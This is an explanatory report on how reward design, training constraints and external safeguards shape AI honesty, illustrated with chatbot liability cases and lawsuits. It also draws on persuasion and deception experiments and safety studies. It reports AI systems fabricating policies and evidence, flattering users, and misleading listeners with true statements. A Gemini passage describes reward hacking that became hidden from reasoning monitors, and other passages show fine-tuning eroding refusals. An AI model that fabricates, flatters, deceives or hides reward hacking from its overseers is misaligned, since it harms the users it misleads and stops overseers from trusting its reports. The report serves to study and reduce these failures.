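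Many other American cities let restaurants refuse cash and landlords refuse vouchers, so the model may have repeated the more common rule from its pretraining. That wouldn't explain why it said employers could keep tips, because federal law forbids that too. The system may instead have misread the city's web pages. There is no obvious reason its training would have rewarded illegal advice, but the public record doesn't rule that out. A reviewer who knew the city's business laws would have caught all three wrong answers.

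The third case comes from Cursor, an AI programming tool. In April 2025, some users found that the program logged them out when they switched computers. A support bot that signed its emails "Sam" told one of them that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. No such policy existed. Several users announced that they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of the founders, then apologised, attributed the logouts to a change in login security, and promised to label AI replies to support emails.

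This looks like the kind of fabrication SimpleTOD produced when it announced a booking. The bot had to explain a fault it apparently had no information about, and companies often explain restrictions by citing a policy. If the company had trained the bot to close support requests quickly, the reward would also have favoured this reply, since a firm explanation ends a conversation sooner than "I don't know". Cursor didn't describe the training in its public explanation, but clearly no safeguard checked the email against the company's actual policies before the customer received it.

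### Who is responsible for a chatbot's statements?

Courts in Germany and China have since ruled on similar questions:

| Court | What the system stated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | An association received government funding (false) | Operator liable |
| Hangzhou Internet Court, January 2026 | A university had a campus that doesn't exist | Developer not liable, judgment final |
| Higher Regional Court of Hamm, 12 May 2026 | Two doctors held specialist titles (false) | Clinic must stop the claims, appeal allowed |
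| Munich Regional Court, 28 May 2026 | Two publishers ran subscription scams (false) | Google must stop the claims, not yet final |

The Hamburg case concerned Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026) describes the Hamm case, in which the defendant was a beauty clinic whose chatbot made appointments and answered questions. When someone asked about the clinic's two managing directors, the chatbot called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court also rejected the argument that a chatbot is a third party, and held the doctors responsible regardless of the data behind the answers. DLA Piper found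 no comparable US ruling, though a 2025 California law bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

The Munich case began when someone searched Google for a publisher's name and the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, opened with "Yes" and described subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent name changes. The publishers argued that the summary had mixed in information about unrelated companies (LG München I, 2026). The court classed the summary as Google's own content rather than a search result, so Google couldn't use the legal protections for search engines and hosting services. Connor reports that the court also rejected the defence that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Google said it would appeal.

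Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the Munich ruling as the accountability such products need. The Hangzhou court was more lenient. A user named Liang had asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested suing in that court, according to City News Service. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The court held that an AI system can't make a legally binding promise, and it didn't hold the developer liable for the mistake. Gowling WLG describes the Chinese approach as fault-based, strict about illegal content and more pragmatic about accuracy.

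These outcomes conflict less than they seem to. The Hamm and Munich courts ordered companies to stop making particular claims, whereas Liang sought compensation. Moffatt also sought compensation and won it under a fault-based test, but from a company whose chatbot had misstated the company's own prices. A general-purpose assistant answers questions about millions of organisations, and its developer can't check every answer in advance.

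The judgments are poor evidence about causes. If a company is responsible for a false statement regardless of its cause, the judge does not need to determine the cause. The Munich summary may have combined sources badly, or it may have wrongly confirmed the suggestion in a search that already contained the word "scam". Approval training is known to produce agreement with users, but nothing in the case shows that Google's training caused it here. The clinic's chatbot could have invented the titles because doctors at such clinics often hold them, or because impressive titles attract patients. Checking the statements against reliable records would probably have caught the error in both cases.

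### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's unusually detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), mentions the risks of emotional over-reliance and harm to mental health but identifies no one who was harmed.

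During RL, OpenAI scores replies on several signals, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each of the other changes had looked beneficial when tested separately.

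An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that correcting a user earns 1 point more than flattering them, and that each of three changes reduces this lead by 0.4. Any one change leaves correction ahead by 0.6, so testing each change separately would find that the model still favours correcting users. All three together put flattery ahead by 0.2, so the optimal policy favours flattery, and how strongly depends on the KL penalty.

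OpenAI's checks before launch did not stop the update. Automatic tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version, as one would expect if the fault was excessive agreement. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's launch requirements did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because users had responded well. It has since promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch.

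According to OpenAI, the training goal and a missing safeguard both contributed to the sycophancy. This is consistent with controlled experiments in which training on user ratings made models more agreeable. A tendency to agree inherited from pretraining can't explain the sudden change by itself, because these updates alter later stages of training. It is still unclear how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't report how the same update would have behaved without the ratings or how often the released version gave sycophantic replies.

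### Lawsuits by American states

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026), the state is suing under product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices law, and wants penalties and limits on collecting data from children under 13. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws, accusing OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that these states want courts to order changes to the product, and that some of their demands would restrict self-improving models unless their developers can show that the models are aligned with human values.

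ChatGPT's intended purpose is very broad, including study, work and everyday advice. The states' allegations concern several kinds of failure, and no court has yet ruled on them. In three of the cases that the Florida Attorney General describes:

- Sam Nelson, a teenager in Texas, died after ChatGPT advised that it was safe to combine kratom, a drug sold as a supplement, with the anti-anxiety medicine Xanax.
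- Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide after long conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged the plan and discouraged a step that might have led someone to intervene.
- Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school, spent weeks believing ChatGPT's claims that he had made a mathematical breakthrough and broken modern cryptography. He bought a paid subscription when ChatGPT told him that he needed one for the work.

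The likely causes of these cases differ. The alleged advice to Nelson was a false statement about medicine, so it may have come from an error in pretraining, though a model trained to please might also be less likely to object. The replies to Raine are harmful whether or not they were false, and a safeguard could have ended the conversation or brought in a person. The Brooks case looks most like the result of approval training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun these conversations with a model trained on a different reward.

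Even a complete transcript may not show what caused a death. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some people in crisis will have talked to it shortly before they died, whether or not its replies contributed. The transcript can still show that a reply was dangerous.

Florida alleges that OpenAI deliberately designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic, because longer conversations bring in training data and subscriptions. OpenAI describes the sycophancy of its April update as an unintended side effect. Both accounts fit the behaviour, since a reward for user approval can increase agreement whether or not anyone at the company wants it to. Internal documents might settle whether it was intended. Florida also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". We can't tell how much of this is sycophancy without knowing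 how often "yes" was the right answer.

Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT had no age verification and that the parental controls introduced in September 2025 worked only if a family chose to link its accounts. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter limits and parental controls, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In reply to the October suits, the company called its protections for young people industry-leading, said that "no system can be perfect", and promised more safeguards.

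*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said nearly nine in ten teenage ChatGPT users turn to it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. These figures describe typical use, while the lawsuits concern the few users who had long, intense conversations. If 1% of teenagers spent five hours a day with ChatGPT and the rest spent ten minutes, the average would still be just under 13 minutes.

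## Tests of constraints built into training

When a developer adds several rewards together, a large enough gain on one can outweigh a loss on another, as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update suggests. The developer can instead set a limit, for example that at most 1% of replies may contain a false claim, and train for the highest task reward within that limit.

### From a limit to a penalty

Let f(x) be 1 if reply x contains a false claim and 0 if it doesn't, and let ε be the largest share of false replies that the developer will accept. With the other symbols as in the KL formula, the problem is to maximise

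Σ π(x) r(x) − β KL(π‖π₀), subject to Σ π(x) f(x) ≤ ε.

Training algorithms usually need a single score, without side conditions. The standard solution is to move the condition into the score with a multiplier λ, which can't be negative:

Σ π(x) [r(x) − λ f(x)] − β KL(π‖π₀) + λε.

For a fixed λ, the last term is constant, so this is ordinary training with a penalty of λ points for each false reply. The algorithm raises λ while the model produces too many false replies and lowers it when the model is well below the limit. A developer who instead picks a penalty by hand finds out only after training how many false replies the model still produces.

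*Safe RLHF*, by Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), is the best-known early use of this method for language models. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a "cost model" on the harmlessness judgments, and adjusted λ automatically during RL. After three rounds, the share of harmful replies on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and the model became more helpful.

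A limit on an average can still allow serious harm to a few people. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the system gives harmful advice to half of them, only 1% of all users receive harmful advice. A developer who wants to protect that group needs a separate limit for it, and therefore a way to recognise its members.

### A penalty for the invented charger

In the iPhone sale, the reply that made up a charger scored 5.48 points more than the honest answer. With a β of 2, this difference raised the fabrication rate from the model's initial 10% to 63%. Suppose a judge now checks the seller's claims and catches each false one half the time. A penalty of P points then lowers a false reply's score by P/2 on average.

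- To return to 10%, the average cost has to cancel the gap, so P = 2 × 5.48, or about 11.
- To reach 1%, the odds must fall from 1 in 9 to 1 in 99, which is 11 times lower. This takes another 2 × ln 11 = 4.80 points of average cost, so P = 2 × (5.48 + 4.80), or about 21.

A penalty of 11 therefore only cancels the effect of the sales reward, so the model still invents the charger as often as the pretrained model did. A smaller penalty leaves the model less truthful than it was before task training, even though the reward includes a term for truthfulness.

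False alarms make a penalty less effective. If the judge also flags 10% of honest answers, the average penalty for dishonest answers is only 0.4P higher than for honest ones, and the developer must set P to about 14 to return to the inherited rate.

### Prosecutors rewarded for changing a juror's mind

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compares several remedies on the same task, using 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small open model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. A larger model plays the juror, who can't see the list. The prosecutor makes three arguments, and after each one the juror reports a probability of guilt between 0 and 1.

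The reward was the change in the juror's belief over the three rounds, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The researchers trained on 1,121 cases for 100 steps of RL and tested on the remaining 100 cases. Because the evidence is a closed list, a judge model can check whether the prosecutor has invented something. This check would be much harder in an open debate about politics.

With a stubborn juror, whose belief starts at 0.1 and can rise by at most 0.9, training raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six, even though the prompt told the prosecutor to "be honest about what you present".

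In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note that wasn't in the evidence and surveillance video from a public house, although the trial took place before 1914, when such video didn't exist. It also told the juror that the evidence raised the probability of guilt above 90%.

The models also fabricated more when persuading a buyer to view a house and when advising a patient on nutrition, two settings they hadn't trained on. The larger model's fabrications more than doubled in these settings.

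Wei and colleagues class 11 of 42 persuasion strategies as misaligned. Four distort the facts, for example by giving false information or spreading rumours, and seven are coercive, for example making threats or telling the juror what to believe. In 8,800 conversations, false information, misrepresentation and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most strongly associated with larger shifts, after adjustment for the case, the model and the prompt. Logical appeals, an honest strategy, were also associated with larger shifts.

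Hackenburg and colleagues found no such advantage for false claims with human participants. The difference may be partly due to the simulated juror's instructions, which said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was always true. The stubborn version was also instructed to demand specific and decisive proof. An invented document is very effective against a juror with both instructions, but a real juror could ask to see the document.

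### Prompts, demonstrations and penalties

The simplest remedy was a longer prompt that defined all 42 strategies and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. The second added a step before RL, fine-tuning the prosecutor on 614 demonstration conversations in which the judge had found no misaligned strategy. The demonstrations came from the prosecutor model itself in one version and from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini in the other.

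The third remedy subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy that the judge found in a game, and ran RL for 200 steps. The penalised models also had the longer prompt. The table shows the change in the number of misaligned strategies per game:

| Remedy | Measured | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer prompt | Before RL | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Prompt and the model's own demonstrations | Before RL | −19.2% | −27.2% |
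| Prompt and GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations | Before RL | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| Prompt and penalty | After RL | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Prompt, GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations and penalty | After RL | −72.1% | −60.5% |

The benefits of the prompt and the demonstrations faded quickly once the models trained on the juror's belief alone. Models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the others but also returned to misaligned strategies. In some conversations, the model noted in its written reasoning which strategies were forbidden, then used them anyway in its argument. The KL formula predicts this, since demonstrations change only the starting model π₀, and when the KL penalty is weak, the reward soon outweighs its influence.

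The penalty's effect lasted because it changed the reward, but the penalty also reduced persuasion. With the prompt and penalty, the shift in the juror's belief grew by 27.3% for the smaller model and 26.0% for the larger one, compared with about 76% and 132% without either. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations improved both sides of the trade-off, with persuasion gains of 31.0% and 48.5%. Wei and colleagues rate the resulting balance as comparable to that of the much more capable GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

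Most of the fall in misconduct was in coercive strategies, while distortion of the facts was harder to reduce. One reason may be that the penalty subtracts 0.3 if a strategy appears anywhere in a game, so six fabrications bring the same penalty as one. Suppose that an honest argument moves the juror from 0.1 to 0.5 and scores 0.4. Adding six invented pieces of evidence might move the juror to 0.9, for a higher score of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Penalizing each fabrication separately would fix this particular problem, though the researchers didn't test it.

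The demonstrations also have a weakness, because filters remove only what they can detect. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that a version of Google's Gemini had acquired from fine-tuning, such as blackmail in a highly contrived test and confusion about the date. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the replies with ones from a different teacher model removed the trait, but deleting the prompts didn't. They don't yet know which features of the remaining data carry such traits. Demonstrations without visible misconduct may therefore still pass on some of the habits of the model that wrote them.

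### Training a model to recognise its own fabrications

A prosecutor model may invent evidence deliberately or because it has lost track of what is on the list. To distinguish these cases, Wei and colleagues took fabricated claims from three stages of training and asked the prosecutor models whether each was a true fact about the case. Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, yet the later models were worse at recognising them. Models also made more mistakes when asked mid-trial, with the conversation so far in view, than when asked separately. Some of the fabrications were therefore probably hallucinations, not deliberate lies.

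If confusion were the main cause, a model that could recognise fabrications should produce fewer of them. The researchers added an exercise to the RL training in which the model labelled claims as true or false. The claims included real evidence, paraphrased evidence, fabrications by the prosecutor and real evidence with one detail changed, so the model couldn't pass by judging them by length or style.

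With the exercise, models became nearly perfect at spotting fabrications but used almost the same number of misaligned strategies per game as models without it. The penalty reduced misconduct but did not make the models much better at detecting fabrications. A model that can identify a fabrication but has no training incentive to avoid it will still use it if it persuades the juror. Such a model is arguably less honest, in the narrow sense, than one that cannot identify the fabrication, because it says things it can recognise as false.

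The same large model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror and judged misconduct. People reviewed its verdicts on 30 conversations and agreed with 95% of them, but they saw those verdicts before making their own judgments, which may have raised the agreement rate. The pattern was similar with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the juror and with a 14-billion-parameter prosecutor. No human jurors took part, and nobody has run the comparison on a model of the size that companies deploy.

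### Penalising false beliefs instead of false statements

A penalty on false statements doesn't cover a seller who misleads with true ones. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, therefore measured what the listener ends up believing. In their main experiment, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house with five features: whether it is big and quiet, and whether it has a garage, a basement and a backyard. Another model estimates the buyer's beliefs. The score, called belief misalignment, is

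(distance from the truth after the conversation − distance before it) / number of the seller's turns,

where the distance adds up the errors in the buyer's beliefs over the features. The researchers asked 20 people to rate 60 conversations for deception. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements.

Because the score adds up the features, a true statement can cancel a lie. For example, a seller might be describing a small house with a backyard to a buyer who starts with a belief of 0.5 about every feature. If the seller calls the house spacious, the buyer's belief that it is big might rise to 0.9, which adds 0.4 to the distance. If the seller also mentions the backyard, the buyer's belief that the house has one might rise to 0.9 too, which subtracts 0.4. The total is zero, the same as if the seller had said nothing, although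 the buyer now expects a big house.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B in several ways and compared the results. Task reward measures success at persuading the buyer, and both scores run from 0 to 1:

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
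| RL for task reward only (KTO) | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| RL for both goals (KTO) | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| RL against deception (PPO) | 0.40 | 0.11 |

KTO and PPO are training algorithms. The 77.6% cut in deception reported in the abstract compares the model in the table's last row with Meta's chat version. Compared with the model that training started from, the cut is about 74%. The table lists the last-row model as trained to minimise deception. A separate model, trained for both task success and low deception, improved less. The best result therefore doesn't show how much deception would remain after training on a task reward with a penalty for deception.

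The average task reward fell by about a quarter, although Abdulhai and colleagues report no significant sacrifice in task performance. The fall looks small next to the wide variation in scores between conversations. But if the averages cover the about 2,400 conversations that the researchers held back for testing, a fall of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the drop may not have been caused by making the model more honest. The model trained only for task reward also dropped to 0.40, so something about the RL may have reduced performance regardless of the goal. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations reduced deception by 40% without lowering task reward.

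Prompting models to be truthful had inconsistent effects. The score of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 0.48 to 0.33, while that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama rose from 0.67 to 0.75. Meta's general chat training also had mixed effects. It lowered the small Llama model's score for nutrition advice from 0.44 to 0.13, but raised its score for selling houses from 0.37 to 0.49 in the researchers' first set of tests. A developer can't assume that training for honesty in one job carries over to another where deception helps the model succeed.

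### Written principles and safe completions

Human annotators can't review every reply during training, so developers often write down what they want and have a model apply it. Anthropic described one such method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). In the first stage, a model answers harmful requests, then criticises and revises its answers using written principles, and the developers fine-tune it on the revisions. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of replies using the principles, and its choices train the preference model that supplies the reward for harmlessness. People still compared the replies for helpfulness.

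Anthropic's crowd workers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained with human harmlessness labels, and about as helpful. It was also less evasive, tending to explain its objections to a request instead of just declining. The principles in that experiment mostly concerned harm. The same method could include a principle against false claims about a product, but the model applying it would need access to the product data.

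OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) addresses a weakness of refusal training, which teaches a model to decide whether a request is acceptable and then either answer fully or decline. This works badly for questions with both innocent and dangerous uses, such as how much energy it takes to ignite a firework. Safe-completion training applies the safety test to the reply instead of the request, so a model can give general safety information and leave out the details that would help someone cause harm.

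The method multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score. If the safety score is zero, the product is zero however helpful the answer is, whereas a high enough task reward could outweigh a subtracted penalty. Suppose a dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a careful partial answer scores 0.6 and 1. The products are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the partial answer.

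OpenAI used safe completions in GPT-5. It reported that the method made models more helpful than refusal training did, and safer, especially on questions whose answers could be used harmlessly or harmfully. The remaining mistakes were also less severe. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they concern dangerous information, so they don't show whether multiplying by a truthfulness score would stop a sales assistant from inventing a charger.

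### Errors the judge can't see

Every method so far depends on a judge, whether a person, a model or a program. The penalty of 21 in the iPhone example worked because the judge had an even chance of catching any false claim. Suppose instead that the judge always catches half of the false claims and never catches the other half. It might check accessories against the advert, for instance, but have no record of how long the seller has used the phone. The overall detection rate is still 50% before training, and the fabrication rates after training are:

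| Penalty | Every false claim has a 50% chance of detection | Half of the false claims are undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 11 | 10% | 46% |
| 21 | 0.9% | 46% |

In the second case, even an infinite penalty leaves the rate at 46%. The penalty eliminates the claims about accessories, but the sales reward makes the uncheckable claims more common. The developer's judge would detect almost no falsehoods, so a 1% constraint would appear to be met.

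The judge in the Old Bailey experiment had a gap of this kind by design. Wei and colleagues found that a model asked only to spot fabrications did so unreliably, so they told it to count only specific inventions, such as a named person, document, date or number. Doubtful cases went into an uncounted category. A prosecutor could therefore avoid a penalty for fabrication by replacing a made-up letter with a vague claim that everyone in the street suspected the defendant, although the judge might catch this under another heading, such as rumour. The researchers don't report whether the penalised models became vaguer.

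In October 2026, Google described a case in which a penalty accidentally reached a model's written reasoning, the text that a model produces before its answer. Developers often read this text to look for reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program pass its tests without doing its job. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the effect appeared in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model:

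- Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%.
- Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there would have been 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones would have quadrupled, from 11 to 46. A monitor that counted only hacking words would have recorded a large improvement.

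In a comparable run, the developers excluded the reasoning from the penalty, and the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests the penalty caused the silence about hacking. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, which may have come from the task reward.

If a booking assistant's reasoning includes "the tool returned an error, but I'll confirm anyway", penalising that sentence may remove it without stopping the false confirmation. It is safer to penalise confirmations that have no matching reservation, and to leave the reasoning unpenalised so that developers can use it to find what the penalty missed.

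### Losing safety training by accident

A constraint that worked during training can also disappear later. Many companies start from a model that already refuses dangerous requests and fine-tune it on their own examples, such as answers to product questions. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that this could weaken the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, even when the examples were harmless and nobody intended any damage.

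In a real network, the same weights affect many kinds of reply, so training on harmless examples can also change how the model answers dangerous requests. Ordinary fine-tuning often has no KL penalty to limit these changes. The KL formula doesn't predict this effect because it describes a model that can adjust the probability of each reply independently, and in such a model harmless examples would leave the answers to dangerous requests unchanged.

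*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the share of harmful test requests that the Llama model answered unsafely. It also includes results for LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed.

| Safety training | Before | After 100 harmless examples | After 100, with LoRA | After 5,000, with LoRA |
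|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released by Meta | 6% | 75% | 2% | 45% |
| Plus 256 safety examples | 0% | 86% | 25% | 59% |
| Plus 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 60% | 11% | 31% |

The two models with extra safety training started with a perfect score of 0%, but this did not protect them during fine-tuning, and one ended up worse than the model without the extra training. LoRA helped a great deal with small amounts of data but less with larger amounts. A second protective method, which steers training towards solutions that small changes don't disturb, also helped less at the larger scale.

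The released Llama model also lost nearly 14 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so its developer would probably have noticed a problem. Qwen's loss would have been easier to miss, because its MMLU score fell only from 74% to 70% while its unsafe answers rose from 7% to 64%. Other researchers blame unnecessarily aggressive training settings for much of the damage. If they are right, gentler fine-tuning would avoid some of it.

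The fine-tuned model could still recognise dangerous requests. Guo and colleagues measured the signals for refusing and complying at each layer of the network. The refusal signal still grew towards the output, but the compliance signal now grew earlier and ended up stronger. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the refusal signal's original lead.

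This makes the damage fairly easy to repair. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0%, and after fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 were enough. General abilities mostly stayed the same, though one version scored about 11 points lower on one reading test.

The timing of safety tests also matters. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked Qwen3-8B throughout fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. The model's weights moved steadily in the direction that training on harmful data would have taken them. Its safety score had dropped only from about 5 to 4 by the time most of this movement had happened, but then fell below 1. A developer who saw only the small early decline could easily have concluded that the rest of the training was safe.

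A filter for harmful content can't prevent this, because the examples contain none. Wang and colleagues instead score each example by how far it would push the model in the harmful direction, so developers can screen the data before training.

Fine-tuning doesn't always weaken refusals. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, even though they had become less accurate. Testing only refusals would have missed that problem, just as testing only accuracy might miss a loss of refusals. The repair with ten examples restored refusals of openly dangerous requests, but safety examples did little to reduce the subtler harm in Williams and colleagues' therapy setting.

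## Tests of safeguards placed around the model

Later fine-tuning can undo the effects of penalties and safety examples used in training, because those effects exist only in the model's weights. A safeguard outside the model, such as a filter or a fact check, stays in place when the weights change, but it makes its own mistakes, which a company has to measure separately.

Suppose a guest writes to a hotel's assistant on Friday: "My mother has died and I can't go on with Monday's trip. Can I cancel and get my money back?" The hotel lets guests cancel free of charge until 6 p.m. on Saturday and then charges for the first night, £120. In a system with every common safeguard, the question goes through these steps:

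1. An input filter screens the message for signs of danger or abuse.
2. A search program retrieves approved documents, here the cancellation policy.
3. The model drafts a reply from them.
4. A checker compares each claim in the draft with the documents.
5. Ordinary code inserts the deadline and the price from the reservation system.
6. An output classifier screens the finished reply.
7. The system sends the reply, declines to answer or hands the guest over to a member of staff.
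8. A log records the exchange for later review.

### LaMDA's safety filter and search step

Google's LaMDA, a dialogue model with up to 137 billion parameters, was an early system that combined safety checks with source checks. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned it both to write replies and to predict how crowd workers would rate them. The system discarded candidate replies whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, then ranked the rest by how sensible, specific and interesting they were.

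A second stage looked up factual claims. In a conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the model drafted a reply saying that she had inspired the painter Miró, even though Miró was active until the late 1960s and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. The model searched for both names, found no support for the claim and replaced it with a statement from a museum's website that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement.

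With both stages, known sources supported only 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the world. Thoppilan and colleagues warned that reducing safety risks "does not guarantee complete reliability". The same network generated LaMDA's replies and scored their safety, so the replies and the safety filter could share the same errors.

### Screening the guest's message

The words "I can't go on" could trigger a filter for suicide risk. If the system replies only with a crisis number, the guest may miss Saturday's deadline and lose £120. But if the guest is at risk, missing the warning could do far more harm. The system can reduce the harm from a false alarm by giving the crisis number and also answering the question.

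Filters based on general-purpose models both miss unsafe requests and flag harmless ones. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) tested such filters on a system that plans and writes research reports. OpenAI's GPT-4o missed 45% of the unsafe requests and flagged 8% of the harmless ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 36% and also flagged 8%. Both models are now old, and a hotel receives very different messages from those in the test.

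### Answers from approved documents

Retrieval gives the model the hotel's policy, so it doesn't have to rely on what it learned in pretraining. The model can still add claims that aren't in the policy. In this example, the draft correctly explains the Saturday deadline but also promises bereaved guests a full refund at any time.

To measure this kind of fabrication, Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, generated documents from a database of invented facts. Some questions asked about people or details that the documents didn't mention, so any specific answer was a fabrication. Roig, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, tested 35 open-weight models:

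- With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model fabricated answers to 1.19% of these questions, while other leading models did so for 5–7%.
- With 128,000 tokens, fabrication nearly tripled.
- With 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that could read so much text fabricated more than 10% of the time.

A hotel should therefore give the model the cancellation page, not its entire staff manual. It should also test the model on questions the documents can't answer. One large Qwen3 model got about 90% of all questions right with the shortest documents, but it made up answers to more than 20% of the questions about facts missing from the documents.

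Searching the open web is harder, because the system must also find the right source. *HalluHard* (2026), by Fan, Delsad and colleagues, is a deliberately difficult test in which models answer questions about law, research, medicine and programming in three-turn conversations and must cite sources for their factual claims. Web search cut the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%. But GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%.

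Search mostly solved the problem of invented sources. The results for research questions separate this from claims that the cited source doesn't support:

| Model | Wrong or invented source | Claim not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

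A working link can make a false claim look more reliable than it is. *SoK* (2026), a review of systems that combine models with search, cites hallucination rates of up to 33% even in specialised legal research tools that used retrieval.

### Checking each claim

A claim checker should catch the false promise to bereaved guests. It splits the draft into claims, then uses a model to check whether the documents support each one.

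*HalluGuard* (2025) reports the accuracy of several checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims people have labelled as supported or unsupported. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it flags, so random guessing scores 50%. MiniCheck-7B, a small specialised checker, scored 77.4%, and the much larger general model Qwen3-32B scored 77.6%. MiniCheck's results ranged from 59.2% on expert questions to 88.0% on its best dataset.

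Suppose a checker misses 22.6% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 22.6% of supported ones. If 5 of every 100 claims are unsupported, it will catch about 4 of them but also flag about 21 of the 95 supported claims, so only about 15% of its flags will be correct.

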